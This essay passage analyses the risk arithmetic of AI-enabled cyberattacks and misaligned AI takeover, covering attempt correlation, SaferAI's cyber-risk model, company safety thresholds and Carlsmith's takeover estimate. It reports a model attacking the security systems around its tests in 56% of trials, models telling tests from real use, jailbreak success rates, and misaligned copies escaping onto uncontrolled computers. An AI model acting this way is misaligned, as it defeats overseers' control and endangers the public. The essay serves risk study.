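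An insurer covering ordinary thefts might care mostly about the average. But if a single success would be a permanent catastrophe, the important quantity is the chance of at least one, which depends heavily on how the attempts are related.

| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| Five batches of ten, and each batch succeeds or fails together | 10% |
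| All succeed or fail together | 2% |
| Each failure teaches defenders enough to halve the next chance | 4% |
| The same, but defenders notice only every fifth failure | 18% |
| Attackers learn instead, and each failure raises the next chance by a twentieth | 99% |

Learning can matter more than the number of attempts. If defenders halve the risk after each failed attempt, nearly all the danger comes from the first few attempts, and a thousand attempts would be hardly more dangerous than fifty. If the attackers learn instead, the fiftieth attempt has a 22% chance of success.

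Defenders can learn from a failure only if they notice it and can still make repairs afterward. A homeowner learns nothing from a burglar who tries a locked window and leaves no trace. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, makes the related point that irreversible sabotage by AI systems "would generally mean unnoticed" sabotage.

Many organisations learn from successful attacks, as Equifax did when it improved its security after one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that nobody can learn this way from an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover. The lessons would have to come from failed attempts and smaller attacks that people survived. Those lessons may be incomplete, since an AI's failed attempt to take over one company's network may reveal little about how it would attack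 a government.

### A model of AI-enabled cybercrime

The most detailed public attempt to estimate the four terms comes from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

They first estimated each term for a world in which AI gave attackers no real help. Then they asked experts how the term would change if attackers had an AI that could complete a given task from one of two standard tests, one with 40 hacking puzzles and the other with 40 real software flaws. A computer then drew many combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for total harm.

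Filling in even one model took a lot of expert time. Nine cybersecurity specialists made estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, discussed their estimates and then revised them in a second round. For the other eight kinds of attack, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers. In a small check on this kind of review, described in the method paper, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three.

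The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases, most of all for amateur phishing. None of the four terms consistently accounted for the change. The number of attempts per actor, which should reflect attackers' persistence and their ability to fail with little consequence, was never the largest cause. The simulated experts explained that more attempts would bring a greater risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. If they are right, the ability to fail with little consequence matters less in computer crime than the maxim suggests.

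However, this finding depends on estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, which the simulated experts seemed worst at. In the one case that both groups judged, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts thought AI would raise the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in places by over ten times as much. The human experts also disagreed with one another most about quantities, and one seems to have overlooked the starting figure and given an answer three times lower.

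The two cases in which risk fell, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, deserve even less trust. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled operators, which is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages for reasons unrelated to AI.

Coverage asymmetry plays only a small part in the model. Each kind of attack follows one path, but an attacker may have several techniques for a step on that path. If the attacker can try two independent techniques that each work 30% of the time, the chance of passing the step is 51%. If there is time for only one, the chance is 30%. The modeller has to decide which case is realistic, and this determines how much the attacker gains from having more than one technique.

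Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assumed that no safeguards limited attackers' use of the AI's dangerous abilities. The results therefore describe what might happen if attackers improved while defenders and AI companies did nothing new to stop them. Murray and colleagues call the figures illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them. They published the figures so that critics could say exactly which ones they would change.

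Misaligned AI is harder to fit into such a model. Jackson and colleagues note that the established frameworks for cyber risk assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly, and that some treat factors as independent when they are not. For crime, a modeller can start from past attacks and ask what AI adds, but has no such starting point for AI systems that escape human control.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

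AI companies rarely multiply all four terms. In their safety frameworks, they mostly describe a dangerous ability and what they will do once a model has it. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of these commitments are voluntary. Murray and colleagues object that a company that never estimates the risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

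OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for computer attacks, and a model reaches the one called "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI warned that this "may upset the current cyberoffense-cyberdefense balance" by increasing the number of attacks.

The "Critical" level depends more on the chance of success. A model reaches it if it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI feared that a single actor could then cause a catastrophe. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

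GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, which included a perfect score on a test of exploit-writing and a working attack that broke out of a well-protected browser. These results are strong evidence that the model can break into a system, but much weaker evidence on whether an attacker using it could stay hidden through the later steps of an attack.

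The 2025 framework said that OpenAI would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its protections, then released the model on 3 September with extra restrictions. OpenAI was already revising the rules by then. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that models were approaching or reaching thresholds the company had mostly written in 2023.

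An attacker also needs to get past the model's safeguards only once. In tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with computer attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts without penalty, at least one would succeed 59% of the time with Astra and nearly always with GPT-5.6 Sol. In practice, OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to suspicious ones, so each refusal may make the next attempt harder.

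OpenAI treats harmful actions by the model itself as a separate danger. It gave models very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but seeing no attempts in testing can't rule out a low rate. A model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 tests without an incident, and a widely used model carries out far more than 100 tasks.

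Anthropic has four thresholds, none of them specifically for computer attacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons and largely concern how many actors are capable of making and using them. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace experts so rare that there may be only hundreds in the world. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage. Such systems would start with several steps of an attack already done. The fourth covers AI that could automate research and so speed up all the other dangers.

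Anthropic expects to keep meeting its standard for known weapons but says it can't guarantee this against "continually adaptive attackers". It also promises a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards. These reports are closer to a full risk estimate than a threshold is, although the policy doesn't require them to include a number.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that in earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. The company now argues that if it stopped alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is the same problem as Hirshleifer's flood wall, because an attacker needs only one capable model with poor safeguards. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but every company could use it to justify continuing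 development.

One criterion in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was whether a model would help with major cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. In principle this covers all four terms, but a company applying it still needs a way to estimate from a test score how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would do.

Some researchers want companies to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The template breaks this claim down by attacker, method and target. Whoever writes a safety case is in the defender's position, because one overlooked route to harm can undermine the whole argument.

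### An estimate of takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known step-by-step estimate of the risk from misaligned AI. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he split the risk into six claims about the world by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, acts and understands how power works | 65% |
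| They have strong reasons to do so | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Some of this grows until people have permanently lost nearly all power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

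The asymmetry between attack and defence mainly affects the probability of the fifth claim. Having many routes to power would raise that probability, as would AI systems that kept trying after failures. Detection would lower it, and so would learning, because a trillion dollars of damage would be hard to overlook and people would presumably respond. The total would rise to about 10% if the attacker's advantages raised the fifth figure from 40% to 80%, and fall to about 2.6% if defenders lowered it to 20%. Even if takeover were certain once the fourth claim came true, the total would be only 13%, with the other figures unchanged.

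David Thorstad, also a philosopher, criticised the estimate in a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*. One of his main objections was that Carlsmith had argued too briefly for the claim that AI systems with imperfect aims would tend to seek power. Thorstad thought such a large claim needed much more support.

Thorstad's objection can change the total far more than any view about attack and defence. Lowering the probability of the third claim from 40% to 1%, while keeping Carlsmith's other figures, gives a total of about one in 800. The behaviour of models in 2026 partly answers the objection. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to breach the security systems around its test show that a model may break rules to complete a task even when no person wants it to. They don't show that it was seeking lasting power, let alone that it would seek power over everyone.

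Other critics think this kind of calculation underestimates the risk. People assigning six separate probabilities may hesitate to put any of them near 100%, and multiplying the six compounds these small doubts. Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's first five figures raises the result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 2%. Few people could be confident that their judgement of such questions was accurate to within ten points.

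### Common errors

The most obvious mistake is to treat the maxim as a probability. An attacker may need to be lucky only once, but even one success can be very unlikely. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, fifty independent attempts have about a one-in-20,000 chance of at least one success.

Assuming that defenders never adapt can turn modest figures into alarming ones. If AI doubles all four terms, average harm rises sixteenfold. If defenders use the same AI to bring the chance of success and the damage back to their old levels, it rises only fourfold. Assuming that defenders adapt immediately is just as wrong for a hospital that takes more than a year to install a patch, so a good estimate needs a separate figure for slow defenders.

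An analyst can also easily count one advantage twice. Suppose an expert says that an attacker has a 10% chance of success "because they will keep trying until something works". The 10% already accounts for persistence, so multiplying it by five attempts would count persistence again. The same mistake is possible with Carlsmith's fourth and fifth claims. Because they concern whether "some" systems will seek power and succeed, their probabilities already account for there being many systems.

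Risk estimates can also count defenders' advantages twice. If an attacker has an 80% chance of completing each of five steps, and that figure already accounts for the risk of being caught, the chance of completing all five is 33%. Adding a sixth step called "avoid detection", with a 50% chance, would wrongly cut it to 16%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* advises leaving out steps that can fail only for reasons an earlier step already covers.

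Another error is to read a test without defenders as a forecast. Mythos Preview took over an unguarded network in three of ten attempts. That 30% is a value for only one term in a risk estimate, for one kind of target, with the chance of detection set to zero. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies support, told a US congressional committee that future tests should follow realistic accounts of how attackers operate (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

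Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. An estimate can help governments identify which missing fact would change their decision, although it can't resolve the dilemma.

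### When capable attackers stop being rare

Many alarming estimates give too little weight to the scarcity of capable attackers. Few people want to cause mass death, and few of those have had the skill to do it. Aum Shinrikyo had money and intent, but its biological attacks still failed. If an estimate implies that dozens of groups could already have caused a catastrophe, its author should explain why none has.

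The standard reply is that AI may end this rarity by giving people who already want to carry out attacks the skill to do so. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out some attack and 1% of them are able to. If AI raises that share to 30%, the number of capable attackers grows from 10 to 300. If each of them makes five attempts, with a 2% chance of success per attempt, the average number of successful attacks rises from one to 30.

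The newcomers would probably be worse at it, though. If only 0.2% of their attempts succeeded, the average would rise to about four. A fourfold increase would still be serious, but it is much smaller than a thirtyfold one. The size of the increase depends on how much an inexperienced attacker can achieve with a good AI system.

The reply already has some support in the case of ordinary crime. Meserole told Congress that relatively unskilled criminals had begun to make money from ransomware written with AI. Like Murphy and Stone, Meserole expected skilled attackers to turn to small, poorly defended targets. In SaferAI's model, AI brought more ransomware attackers to small companies but hardly any more to large ones. For infrastructure, however, the number of attackers in the model grew more at large sites than at small ones.

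This is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because ransomware makes money for attackers, unlike mass murder. Nobody knows how many people would attempt a catastrophe if they had the skill, because such people don't answer surveys and past attacks reveal only those who were able to try. Murray and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem. If no amateur has ever attacked a uranium plant, the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any amount of help from AI still gives zero, so the modeller has to choose a starting number with almost nothing to base it on.

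Misaligned AI could make capable attackers common much more suddenly. A person who wants to do harm has to acquire the skill, whereas a highly capable model with harmful aims would already have it, and so would every copy. A company might create thousands of such attackers by releasing one product. However, the copies may share weaknesses, so their combined chance of success could be closer to the 2% for a single attempt in the fifty-attempt example than to the 64% for all fifty. A developer that caught one copy attempting harm could shut down the rest, unless some were already running on computers the developer didn't control.
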